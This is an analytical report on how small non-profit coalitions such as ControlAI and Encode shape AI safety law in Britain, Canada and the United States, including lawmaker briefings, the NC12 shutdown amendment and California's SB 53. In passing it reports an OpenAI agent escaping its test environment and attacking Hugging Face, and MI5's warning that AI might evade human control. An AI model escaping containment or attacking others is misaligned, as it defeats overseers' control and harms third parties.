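# How small non-profit coalitions gain influence over AI safety policy

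## Who the advocacy groups are and how influence is measured

AI safety policy is the set of laws, official guidance and company rules meant to prevent artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, such as chatbots hurting children or systems escaping human control. Non-profit advocacy groups, many of them very small, take part in making it. In 2025 and 2026, California, New York and Illinois each enacted a law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and one group with ten listed staff claims a part in all three. Such groups often work in advocacy coalitions, in which organisations keep their separate identities but act together on a policy demand. It is hard to tell whether they change decisions or mostly associate themselves with decisions that would have been made anyway.

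### The kinds of group and their size

Frontier-risk groups work on the dangers of the most capable models, such as loss of human control or help with biological weapons. ControlAI, which is active in Britain, the United States and Canada, is also a single-harm group, meaning one that campaigns on a single kind of damage. It focuses on human extinction through superintelligence, which is AI that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, written for the organisation by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, puts its 2025 team at fewer than 15 people. Encode, which promotes AI bills in US states and in Congress, lists ten people.

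The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which brings lawmakers together with business leaders and security experts, is smaller still. Its 2024 tax return, which the non-profit data site Siviq reproduces, lists four employees. That headcount somewhat understates the Fund's size, because it spent $2.39 million that year and paid nearly three-quarters of it to outside lobbyists, lawyers and other contractors. People also move between these groups. Nathan Calvin, the Fund's senior policy counsel in 2024, is now Encode's general counsel.

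Child-safety groups vary far more in size. Common Sense Media, which reviews films, games and apps for parents and also lobbies, is a large organisation. ProPublica's *Common Sense Media* page, built from tax filings, shows spending of $43.6 million in 2024, and a copy of the 2023 return at the non-profit database GuideStar lists 176 employees. ParentsTogether Action, which organises parents on issues from childcare to online safety, spent about a tenth as much. According to Siviq's *Parentstogether Action* page, it had 31 staff in 2024, all on a payroll it shares with a sister charity. Its income was much higher in the election years of 2022 ($4.1 million) and 2024 ($5.0 million) than in 2023 ($1.0 million).

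Digital-rights groups came to AI through their work on privacy, surveillance and discrimination. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington organisation that litigates and files complaints with regulators, spent $3.37 million in 2024, according to its ProPublica page.

These groups also join umbrella coalitions. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organisations on four continents, and its steering committee includes the Future of Life Institute, which works on frontier risk, and Mila, the Quebec AI research institute. It coordinates its members' policy work and tests messages for them. Such coalitions make it harder to count independent supporters, because a letter with fifty signatures may represent fifty separate judgements or one that the organisations agreed to share.

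"Small" here means between four and about thirty staff and, where the accounts are public, a budget of $2 million to $5 million. These figures overstate the effort on AI at ParentsTogether and EPIC, which spread their money over many issues. Miotti and colleagues put the cost of one California ballot fight, over the employment status of gig drivers, at roughly $220 million, about ninety times what the Action Fund spent in 2024.

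### What the law lets each group do

American groups choose among legal forms, and those with greater tax advantages allow less political activity. A 501(c)(3), named after a section of the tax code, is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. It may not support or oppose candidates, and it may lobby only within limits. Most charities can opt for a formula that caps their lobbying at 20 per cent of the first $500,000 they spend on their mission, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next, and 5 per cent of the rest, up to $1 million a year. The formula would let a charity that spends as much as EPIC spend about $320,000 a year on lobbying. Common Sense Media is big enough to reach the $1 million ceiling.

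Donors to a 501(c)(4), or "social welfare" organisation, cannot deduct their gifts, but the organisation may lobby for its cause without limit. It may also take part in elections as long as that is not its main activity. The Action Fund, which has this form, spent $501,237 on lobbying fees in 2024, when the formula would have limited a charity of the same size to about $270,000. ParentsTogether Action, whose donors also get no deduction according to ProPublica's *Parentstogether Action* page, reported $1.6 million of political spending that year, or 37 per cent of its total. A charity could not have spent any of that on elections. A 501(c)(4) can also keep its donors' names from the public, which makes it harder to work out whose interests it serves.

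Many organisations run both a charity and a lobbying group. The Center for AI Safety, the Action Fund's sister research charity, took in $10.2 million in 2024, according to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* profile, compared with the Fund's $3.6 million. Tax-deductible donations to the charity can fund research and public education, while the sister organisation pays the lobbyists. A four-person lobbying group may therefore have a much larger group of experts at its sister charity.

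A super PAC is a committee set up to spend money on elections. It may raise and spend unlimited sums from individuals and companies, as long as it does not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission.

In Britain, a registered charity may campaign for a change in the law if the change serves its charitable purpose, but it cannot exist for a political purpose or back a party. A non-profit that wants more freedom can stay off the charity register and do without the tax relief. ControlAI has done this. Its *About Us* page lists it as a private company limited by guarantee in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States. Britain has no real counterpart to the super PAC, because election law caps what outside campaigners may spend in the run-up to a general election and requires the larger ones to register.

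### Standing, access and influence

Standing, access and influence are different achievements, though advocates often present them as one. A group has standing when officials, companies or journalists treat its view as one they must hear. It has access when decision-makers give it meetings, hearings or replies. It has influence only when a decision differs from what it would have been without the group.

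A group can have standing and access but still lack influence. ControlAI counts more than 300 meetings with lawmakers and 120 public supporters among them, which is good evidence of standing and access. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham in September 2026 to back a bill to ban superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. A demand that recently sounded eccentric had gained parliamentary support but had not changed government policy.

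A group's standing with policymakers can also depend on whether it acknowledges objections to its position. For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) sent questionnaires to twelve senior decision-makers in North America and Europe. One of them, an anonymous senator, needs interest groups' help to cover the job's range of issues. The senator asks each group who disagrees with it and why, and discounts any group that leaves out a major objection. Few respondents dealt regularly with interest groups from outside their own institution, although many were easy to reach with a message. The study is small and self-described as preliminary, but the senator's rule shows how a group might get a meeting and lose standing during it.

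A group can matter at several stages of a policy, and different kinds of work count at each.

The first stage of influence is setting the agenda, when somebody decides that a problem deserves official time. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House of Representatives, with more than two dozen members. It also reports that outside groups are pressing the incoming Democratic majority to hold hearings with technology executives. The next stage is access, when members and their staff choose whom to consult.

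Outsiders can then have considerable influence over the text of a bill, particularly in California, where an outside organisation may act as a bill's sponsor. The sponsor proposes the bill, helps draft it and organises support, while a legislator carries it as its author. Encode was a sponsor of the state's frontier-model law, SB 53. In Washington, ControlAI has shared a draft ban with congressional offices in both parties, Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Small changes of wording at this stage can determine how effective a law is. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, contains a preemption provision, which would override state laws on the same subject. According to Lau and colleagues, the bill's Democratic co-author was reworking the provision in November 2026 so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

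A bill that passes the legislature may still not become law. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the Action Fund co-sponsored, passed both chambers in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Once a law is enacted, groups can also try to influence its enforcement through complaints, court filings and pressure on regulators. Encode filed a brief in the litigation over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure and co-led a campaign on the conversion, which Delaware's attorney general was reviewing.

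### Why credit is hard to assign

Influence is hard to measure because nobody can observe how the same decision would have gone without the group. All the observable evidence fits several explanations.

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Encode says that it built and still runs the coalition that defeated such attempts, and this may well be true. Its lobbying report in the US Senate (2025) disclosure database, posted three weeks after the vote, lists expenses of $50,000. It is hard to tell how much this spending achieved, because forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors had also objected to the moratorium, and with a margin of 99 to 1, almost any one opponent may have been unnecessary.

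Selection effects make influence harder to measure. Groups with few staff sensibly pick bills that have a chance of passing, and officials tend to meet people they already partly agree with, so lobbying will correlate with success even where it has no effect. Groups and legislators also have reasons to misstate how much influence a group had. A group needs victories to show its donors, and a legislator may want to share credit with allies or keep it all. Some of the most valuable work leaves no trace, such as persuading a staffer to drop a bad clause in one phone call.

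Documents can settle some claims about influence but not others. Public records show that Encode sponsored SB 53. Encode also says it "helped pass" that law, two other state laws and a federal act against deepfake pornography. A list of victories cannot establish that Encode's work contributed to them.

### Three ways of measuring influence

Researchers measure influence in three main ways, and an invented case shows where each goes wrong. Suppose an eight-person group backs a state bill that would require chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine. The group doesn't know that the governor and the leaders of both chambers have already agreed on the bill. It would pass in the same form if the group did not exist, so the group's true influence is zero.

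The method of preference attainment compares the outcome with what the group asked for. Put the strictness of the law on a scale from 0, no law, to 100. The group wants 80 and the law lands at 70. A simple score is the share of the distance from the starting point to the group's goal that the outcome covers:

1 − |80 − 70| / |80 − 0| = 0.875

The group had no influence in this case, despite its high score. Influence is the law's distance from the group's goal without the group minus the distance with it, and since the law lands at 70 either way, this is 10 − 10 = 0. The score can also understate influence. If companies would have cut the same bill down to 10 and the group held it at 30, the score would be only 0.375, while the true influence would be 20 points. The method is easy to apply across hundreds of bills, so researchers can compare active groups with inactive ones that wanted the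 same thing. But it still gives high scores to groups that back positions likely to win anyway, and it treats a group's stated demands as its real goals, when a group may ask for 100 in the hope of getting 80.

Process tracing follows one decision step by step through drafts, emails, calendars and interviews. In the invented case, a researcher might find that the group met the author's staff in March, that a definition from its memo appeared word for word in the April draft, and that a staffer remembers the memo as helpful. This is much better evidence than a score, and if the wording came from the memo, the group did influence the text. If the memo and the draft both copied another state's law, however, the matching wording wouldn't show even that. In either case, the evidence doesn't show that the group got the bill passed. Evidence of the private agreement among the leaders would settle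 that question, but people seldom write such agreements down, and interviewees may not mention them.

A randomised experiment supplies the missing comparison. The group chooses 60 of 120 legislators by lot and briefs only those 60. The two halves otherwise differ only by chance, so a difference between them that is too large for luck must come from the briefing. Suppose 30 of the briefed legislators and 18 of the others sign on as co-sponsors, and 52 in each half then vote yes. The experiment correctly finds no effect on votes, but it also finds a real effect of 20 percentage points on co-sponsorship. The group could truthfully quote that figure as proof that its briefings work, even though they changed nothing in the law.

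Experiments are also of limited use in cases like this one because the decision that mattered rested with three people, too few to randomise usefully. Even with more people, briefed legislators talk to unbriefed colleagues, which makes the two groups harder to compare and can hide a real effect. Experiments therefore work best for small, repeated acts by many officials, such as granting a meeting or answering a letter, and worst for the single large decisions that advocates most want to claim credit for.

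### Five views of how small groups succeed

Advocates and their critics hold five main views on what works. Those who favour direct briefing think that most lawmakers have never heard the risks explained and that plain conversations in individual meetings will persuade them. Others favour modest, well-drafted bills that a legislature can pass and a governor can sign. A third group would focus first on one visible harm and the people who suffered it, because they think a grieving parent sways a committee more than a forecast does. Movement-builders think that officials act when inaction could lose them votes, so public pressure has to come first. Sceptics think that money, outside events and the consent of the industry decide the outcome, and that small groups mostly take credit for results they did little to cause.

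They disagree on several points of fact. The briefers' approach depends on contact with officials changing what officials do, but sceptics doubt that it has much effect. Single-harm campaigners want a narrow demand that anyone can understand, while coalition-builders would accept a looser one to gain more allies. They also disagree about whether a small group's credibility comes from expertise, independence from company money or the number of people behind it, and about whether AI companies change their products because campaigners press them or only when the change already suits them.

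## The view that briefing lawmakers one by one works

Advocates of direct briefing point out that most legislators know little about AI and have little time to learn. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes ControlAI's first months of such meetings in Britain. About 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for basic tasks such as help with a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Several MPs and their staff said that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that they found it refreshing to hear about the risks.

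If lawmakers haven't acted because they know too little about the issue, two people can help by meeting with them. The briefers add that each meeting should end with a clear request, such as signing a public statement. A legislator who signs has to be ready to explain the statement to colleagues and voters, and each signature makes it less risky for the next legislator to sign. The group also learns more from a signature than from a pleasant meeting, because parliamentarians are usually too polite to tell visitors that a meeting was a waste of time.

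### Green-Lowe's case for advocacy over research

Jason Green-Lowe, writing online as "Mass_Driver", made an American version of the argument in May 2025. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied Congress for binding safety rules. García Martínez quotes him at length in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Green-Lowe estimated that three people were researching US AI governance for every one doing advocacy, and he thought the ratio should be reversed. In his view, the core problem is that AI developers have bad private incentives, and a paper does nothing to change those incentives unless somebody takes it to people who can.

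His evidence came from his own meetings. In December 2024, people in at least five congressional offices, including some of Judiciary Committee members, were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Two months later he met a Representative who did not know that humans cannot tell how a large language model works simply by reading it. In April 2025 the director of a district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. By his count, four technology companies had 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024.

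These stories are good evidence that briefings could teach congressional offices something, but they don't establish that the offices would act on it. The three-to-one ratio is weaker support, since nobody knows what the right ratio would be and the briefers rely on research for their material. García Martínez agrees that advocacy urgently needs more money but puts little weight on the ratio.

The Center for AI Policy did not last long enough to test the argument. Green-Lowe appealed for emergency donations in May 2025, and the Center closed later that year for lack of money. Donors may have neglected advocacy, as he complained, or they may have doubted that this group was getting results. The closure fits both explanations equally well. It also shows a weakness of the method for small organisations, whose main asset is personal relationships that can disappear when the staff leave.

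### How ControlAI recruits signatories

ControlAI has tried the method for longer, starting in autumn 2024, when it began briefing British parliamentarians with no contacts in Parliament. In a 2026 assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author describe the process as a five-stage funnel: outreach, briefing, signature, public statement and parliamentary action.

At first García Martínez looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, which was slow. Cold-emailing many more parliamentarians worked better than expected. Staff follow up repeatedly when nobody replies, because they think success depends on an email being at the top of the inbox at the right moment. They end each meeting by asking which colleagues might be interested.

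The briefing usually lasts 45 minutes, with two ControlAI staff present. They start by showing the parliamentarian a 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and the heads of the main AI companies called the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority, and let the parliamentarian read the names. They do this because a stranger from a campaign group lacks the authority to claim on their own that AI could cause human extinction. Then they explain why the signatories are worried. One line they use is that AI is "grown, not built", meaning that developers train a system on data and do not program its abilities line by line. They also bring press cuttings and polling.

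Some of the resistance they meet has little to do with extinction. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for bad chicken recipes. A parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. Another interrupted a briefing halfway through to ask what a single legislator could do, and García Martínez has since tried to bring up practical next steps earlier.

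Lawmakers are asked to sign a statement of three short paragraphs. Signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction risk from AI a global priority. They say that specialised AI brings growth and better public services, while superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. They call on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

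When ControlAI showed a draft to several MPs and staffers, they advised against the word "extinction". García Martínez recalls that they all said, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." ControlAI kept the word, and more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026. The prediction was wrong, but the word may still have put some people off. ControlAI didn't test this by offering a milder version to a comparable set of parliamentarians. The word also appears only in a report of what experts have said, which is easier to sign than a first-person claim that AI may kill everyone.

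### Who signed, and how quickly

By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed just over 70 parliamentarians, and one in three had signed. By 5 May 2026, there were 125 signatories from just over 160 meetings, according to lgonza. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

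The success rate that lgonza reports is about 48.5 per cent. It counts only politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met, and excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting started. Dividing the 125 signatures by the 160 meetings gives 78 per cent, which greatly overstates the briefings' success. Even if all 160 meetings were with non-supporters, a 48.5 per cent success rate would yield only 78 signatures, so at least about 47 of the 125 must have signed without being persuaded by a briefing.

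That counts against the claim that individual briefings win lawmakers' support, but it supports the claim that commitments spread among them. García Martínez describes three phases. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get because early supporters had nobody to point to. More briefings then steadily brought more names. After 40 to 50 supporters, recruiting became easier because signatories introduced colleagues and MPs saw people they trusted taking part.

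The published totals partly support this. About one in three of the first 70 briefings led to a signature, which gives about 23 signatures in roughly eight months, or about three a month. Over the next nine months the total passed 100, a rate of eight or nine a month, although García Martínez was holding briefings at about the same pace. The share of briefings that led to a signature also seems to have risen. If ControlAI counted the same way throughout, around 60 per cent of the later briefings must have succeeded to raise the overall rate from one in three to 48.5 per cent.

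Growth then stopped accelerating. The statement kept gaining about eight signatures a month until May 2026, and in late July *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as more than 125. The most receptive parliamentarians may have signed first. ControlAI had also begun asking for a ban on superintelligence, so its staff may have stopped seeking signatures for the older statement.

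Outside events could also explain part of the rise. García Martínez mentions the visible pace of AI development, and also sexualised deepfakes, which made some parliamentarians doubt that existing law was adequate. Legislators were not randomly assigned to briefings, so the campaign's records cannot separate the effect of the meetings from the effect of these events, or from the openness of those who accepted an invitation.

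Emails from the public did much less. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 of them, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures.

### The comparison with eight other British campaigns

The assessment by lgonza compares this record with eight other campaigns and finds ControlAI's campaign among the fastest and most resource-efficient in recent British political history. Its writers disclose that they have a stake in that finding. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and which collaborates with ControlAI. They got some of their figures from ControlAI, let it comment on a draft, and recommended that donors give it more money.

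The choice of campaigns makes speed hard to compare. Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected pledges from 223,737 voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months, but neither figure is a count of members of a parliament. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, spent 40 years building up all-party groups, while the Conservative Environment Network and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group were organisations of Conservative politicians. The closer matches are Zero Hour, which asks parliamentarians to back a climate and nature bill; the People's Pledge, which sought a referendum on EU membership; and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which demanded a climate change law. The annual rates below are calculated from lgonza's totals.

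| Campaign | What supporters did | Supporters | All supporters per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement | 125 in 16 months | 94 | about 35 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a specific bill | 246 in 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum | 87 in 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| Big Ask | Signed a parliamentary motion | 412 in 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |

ControlAI's lead depends on counting every kind of parliamentarian equally. Among MPs, who have the most power over legislation, it recruited at the same rate as Zero Hour and at well under half the rate of the other two. Its lead also depends on the start date. lgonza counts from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, which would cut ControlAI's overall rate to about 75 a year.

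Another figure slightly overstates the campaign's reach. lgonza calculates that ControlAI reached 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians, compared with the Palestine campaign's 6.8 per cent of councillors. But 125 signatories are 8.9 per cent of about 1,400, which is roughly the membership of the two Westminster houses alone. The calculation seems to include signatories from the devolved legislatures but leave those legislatures out of the total. The 93 signatories at Westminster are about 6.6 per cent of its members.

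"Moderate" would be a fairer rating for ControlAI's request, which lgonza rates as a high commitment, the same as Zero Hour's. lgonza's example of a high commitment is public support for specific legislation, but the ControlAI statement names no bill. Its demand for binding regulation was already in Labour's 2024 election manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is asking the government to do what the party promised.

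ControlAI deserves credit for starting from almost nothing. Only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had previously signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. ControlAI had about three people working on British parliamentarians, whereas the Big Ask had some 200,000 letter-writers and a far larger staff, and the People's Pledge had Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. The comparison supports the claim that a very small team can quickly gain standing for an unfamiliar cause, which is narrower than the claim lgonza makes.

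Signatures are not a reliable sign of progress towards a law. Zero Hour has almost twice as many signatories as ControlAI, but its bill has still not become law. The Big Ask, by contrast, got its Climate Change Act in 2008, three and a half years after the campaign's launch.

### From signatures to debates and an amendment

ControlAI's supporters later acted in Parliament. The Lords held two debates on the subject in January 2026, one on an international moratorium. Lord Fairfax of Cameron initiated the 8 January debate, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). According to the transcript there, one speaker asked ministers to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. The debate could not decide anything because peers held it in Grand Committee, where they do not vote.

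lgonza credits ControlAI with spearheading both debates. Peers had other reasons to be interested, however. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had warned that autonomous AI systems might one day evade human control, and a question to ministers that the House of Lords Library reproduces rests on that warning.

The link to ControlAI is much clearer for new clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, tabled it in March 2026 with drafting help from ControlAI. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) contains the full wording. NC12 would have let ministers take powers to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, if important computer networks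 were compromised, an AI system had helped cause the compromise, and the compromise carried a reasonable likelihood of catastrophe, such as large-scale loss of life or disruption of essential services. Ministers would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI.

The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June 2026 together with many other proposed changes. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page lists the three amendments that MPs voted on that day, all of which they rejected. NC12 was not among them, and the Bill went to the Lords without it. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer whom ControlAI lists as a supporter, proposed a similar "kill switch" there, as TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports.

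By then ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, as Howse (2026) reported on 4 September in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. On 19 October they tabled an amendment of their own, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the government's new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their models and punish those that refuse. Parliament was due to consider the clause on 26 October.

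The British campaign's best candidate for real influence is the government's decision to add AI provisions to this Bill, which came after ControlAI's allies had spent seven months arguing that it should cover AI emergencies. But by then ministers had a strong reason of their own. Ahmed recounts the July news that an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The government's clause also differs from NC12, because it concerns inspection and testing rather than shutdown. Process tracing might settle whether the campaign influenced the clause.

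### Sobel's bill and why it is unlikely to pass

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI wrote with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* page. The bill would ban the development of AI that could seriously damage national security by overriding or evading human authorities. It would also restrict precursor technologies, create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison, and oblige the government to seek a global ban (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). ControlAI clearly influenced the bill's text, but its influence on policy is less clear. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that ministers refused to back the bill but left open the possibility of narrower measures on national security.

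Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, introduced by a backbencher rather than a minister. Such bills rarely become law because the government controls most of the Commons timetable. They normally get 13 Fridays in a parliamentary session, and the 20 MPs who win a ballot have first claim on those. Opponents can keep talking until time runs out. To force a vote, supporters need at least 100 MPs to vote for ending the debate, but most MPs spend Fridays in their constituencies. About 46 MPs supported ControlAI's statement in May 2026. An earlier backbench bill to regulate AI began in the Lords in March 2025, and UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* page (2025) lists no text after its first reading.

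MPs often introduce these bills to draw attention to an issue, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes. Sobel's bill has done fairly well by that standard, since the 70-odd MPs and peers who asked the Prime Minister to back it made a firmer commitment than the original statement required. But supporters don't all want the same thing. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who helps lead the campaign, told Ahmed that success for her would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, as well as guardrails and formal recognition of the threat.

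The briefers have concentrated on backbenchers, while AI companies have had hundreds of recorded meetings with ministers. Backbenchers can sign statements, speak in debates and table amendments, but a government with a secure majority can usually ignore all three. ControlAI has had some access to decision-makers, however, because it has briefed the Prime Minister's office.

### Canada and the United States

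ControlAI has used the method abroad with even fewer people. In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and lgonza credits this work with several hearings on superintelligence. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an American ban on superintelligence. Their bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). ControlAI had been sharing its own draft ban with congressional offices, but the timing alone is weak evidence that this influenced the bill. Several AI company employees had publicly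 endorsed the bill, and likely presidential candidates were rushing to release their own AI plans. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, which Republicans controlled when Sanders and Casar introduced it.

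## The view that modest, well-drafted bills win

Sobel's bill asked for far more than ministers would accept, which advocates of modest bills consider a poor use of a small group's time. They argue that legislators who already worry about AI need staff, technical knowledge and time rather than persuasion, so a group can achieve most by doing part of their work for them. Modest demands suit this approach because legislators can strengthen a weak law later, but not a vetoed bill. Encode and the Secure AI Project, another policy group, have both worked this way in American states.

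### Lobbying as a subsidy to allies

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) sets out a theory that supports this approach. It tries to explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if their job is to persuade. Lobbyists do not seem to be buying votes either. Campaign donors also favour existing supporters, and one analysis of a 1985 farm bill found that farm groups won votes with only about $180 in extra donations. Public-interest groups that have no money to give and no voters to mobilise still get meetings.

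Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists mostly subsidise their allies' work by supplying policy analysis, political intelligence such as head counts, and labour such as drafting amendments and speeches. This lets legislators' offices get more done without changing the legislators' opinions.

Suppose, for example, that a legislator's office has 100 hours to spend and gives 20 of them to AI. A group saves it 20 hours by writing speeches that the legislator had already planned to give. If the office divides its 120 hours in the same proportions as before, AI gets 24 hours, so only four of the donated hours help the group's cause. In an office that already gave AI 60 hours, 12 of the donated hours would go to AI, so under this theory a group gains most by helping its strongest allies.

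A group does better still if its help depends on how much work the office does itself. Hall and Deardorff compare lobbying to a matching grant, in which a funder pays more as the recipient spends more of its own money. If an office works 20 hours on an AI bill and the group matches each hour, the bill gets 40 hours of work and all of the group's time goes to the group's own cause.

Under this theory, a group should help its strongest allies most, seldom lobby undecided legislators and leave opponents alone. Among equally committed allies, it should choose those who can get the most done, such as committee chairs and majority-party leaders.

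ControlAI has followed this advice only in part. It helped Sobel draft his amendment, which is the kind of subsidy Hall and Deardorff describe, but it also sent cold emails to parliamentarians who had shown no interest in AI. The theory is less useful for a new cause with almost no allies. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes have to change minds, though they think the right conditions for this are uncommon. Extinction risk from AI was probably one of the exceptions in 2024.

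The theory also makes it harder for a coalition to claim credit, because an ally would have done some of the work anyway. The ally may even have sought the help, and Ellis and Groll's *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* includes that possibility in a later model.

### What a bill sponsor does in California

In California, this kind of help is part of the recognised role of bill sponsor, which involves more than drafting. Before each committee hearing, the sponsor recruits witnesses, gathers letters of support and answers questions from the staff who write the public analysis of the bill. It tracks likely votes so that the author knows which members to visit. When opponents ask for amendments, the sponsor advises the author on which ones would still leave the bill worth passing. After the final vote, it lobbies the governor to sign the bill.

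Sponsored bills become law more often than other bills. The public broadcaster KQED found that 67 per cent of bills with a listed sponsor became law in the 2013–14 session, compared with 43 per cent of all bills. Kroeger (2022) found in *Groups as Lawmakers* that, from 1993 to 2014, sponsored bills made up 40 per cent of bills introduced but more than 60 per cent of those that became law. These shares imply that a sponsored bill was more than twice as likely to become law as an unsponsored one.

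Some of that gap must come from sponsors choosing bills that can pass. Kroeger compared sponsored bills with similar unsponsored ones and still found a significant difference, but this method can't account for factors researchers don't observe, such as a private word from the governor's office. Disclosure is also voluntary, and everyone KQED interviewed thought the public record missed some sponsored bills. Kroeger also found that legislators rely less on outside groups' bills as they gain experience, which fits the subsidy theory well because newcomers have the most to gain from outside expertise.

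### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, carried both of California's frontier-model bills, SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy, sponsored both. The third sponsor was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund for SB 1047 and the Secure AI Project for SB 53.

SB 1047 would have regulated what developers did as well as what they disclosed. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), before training a model, developers would have needed a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to hire outside auditors.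 A new state board would have issued guidance and updated the rules. Penalties could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first offence, and 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large models even when people used them for harmless tasks, and that it lacked sufficient evidence. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He then asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, led the group.

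SB 53 began in 2025 as a much smaller bill that would have protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0. On 17 June, the governor's experts published their final report, which recommended more transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener announced amendments based on the report on 9 July, and Encode AI (2025) welcomed them the same day. Having outside drafters ready probably helped him respond within about three weeks.

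The bill became weaker over the summer. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed adding annual outside audits from 2030 and a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare small companies. By September legislators had dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They had also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which left outside testers unprotected. Instead of publishing their assessments of the risks from models they used internally, developers would send confidential summaries to a state office. One change strengthened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

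The remaining provisions mainly required disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must publish a report with each new frontier model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

Two trade associations, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which represents technology executives, thanked legislators for these concessions but still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. Both groups wanted a 60-day period to correct violations before any penalty. Anthropic supported the bill and contrasted its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

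The committee's list of supporters has 56 entries, including unions, child-safety groups and AI researchers. It has fewer separate organisations than entries because Encode appears under three names. The list also includes the University of California, which was the preferred host for CalCompute.

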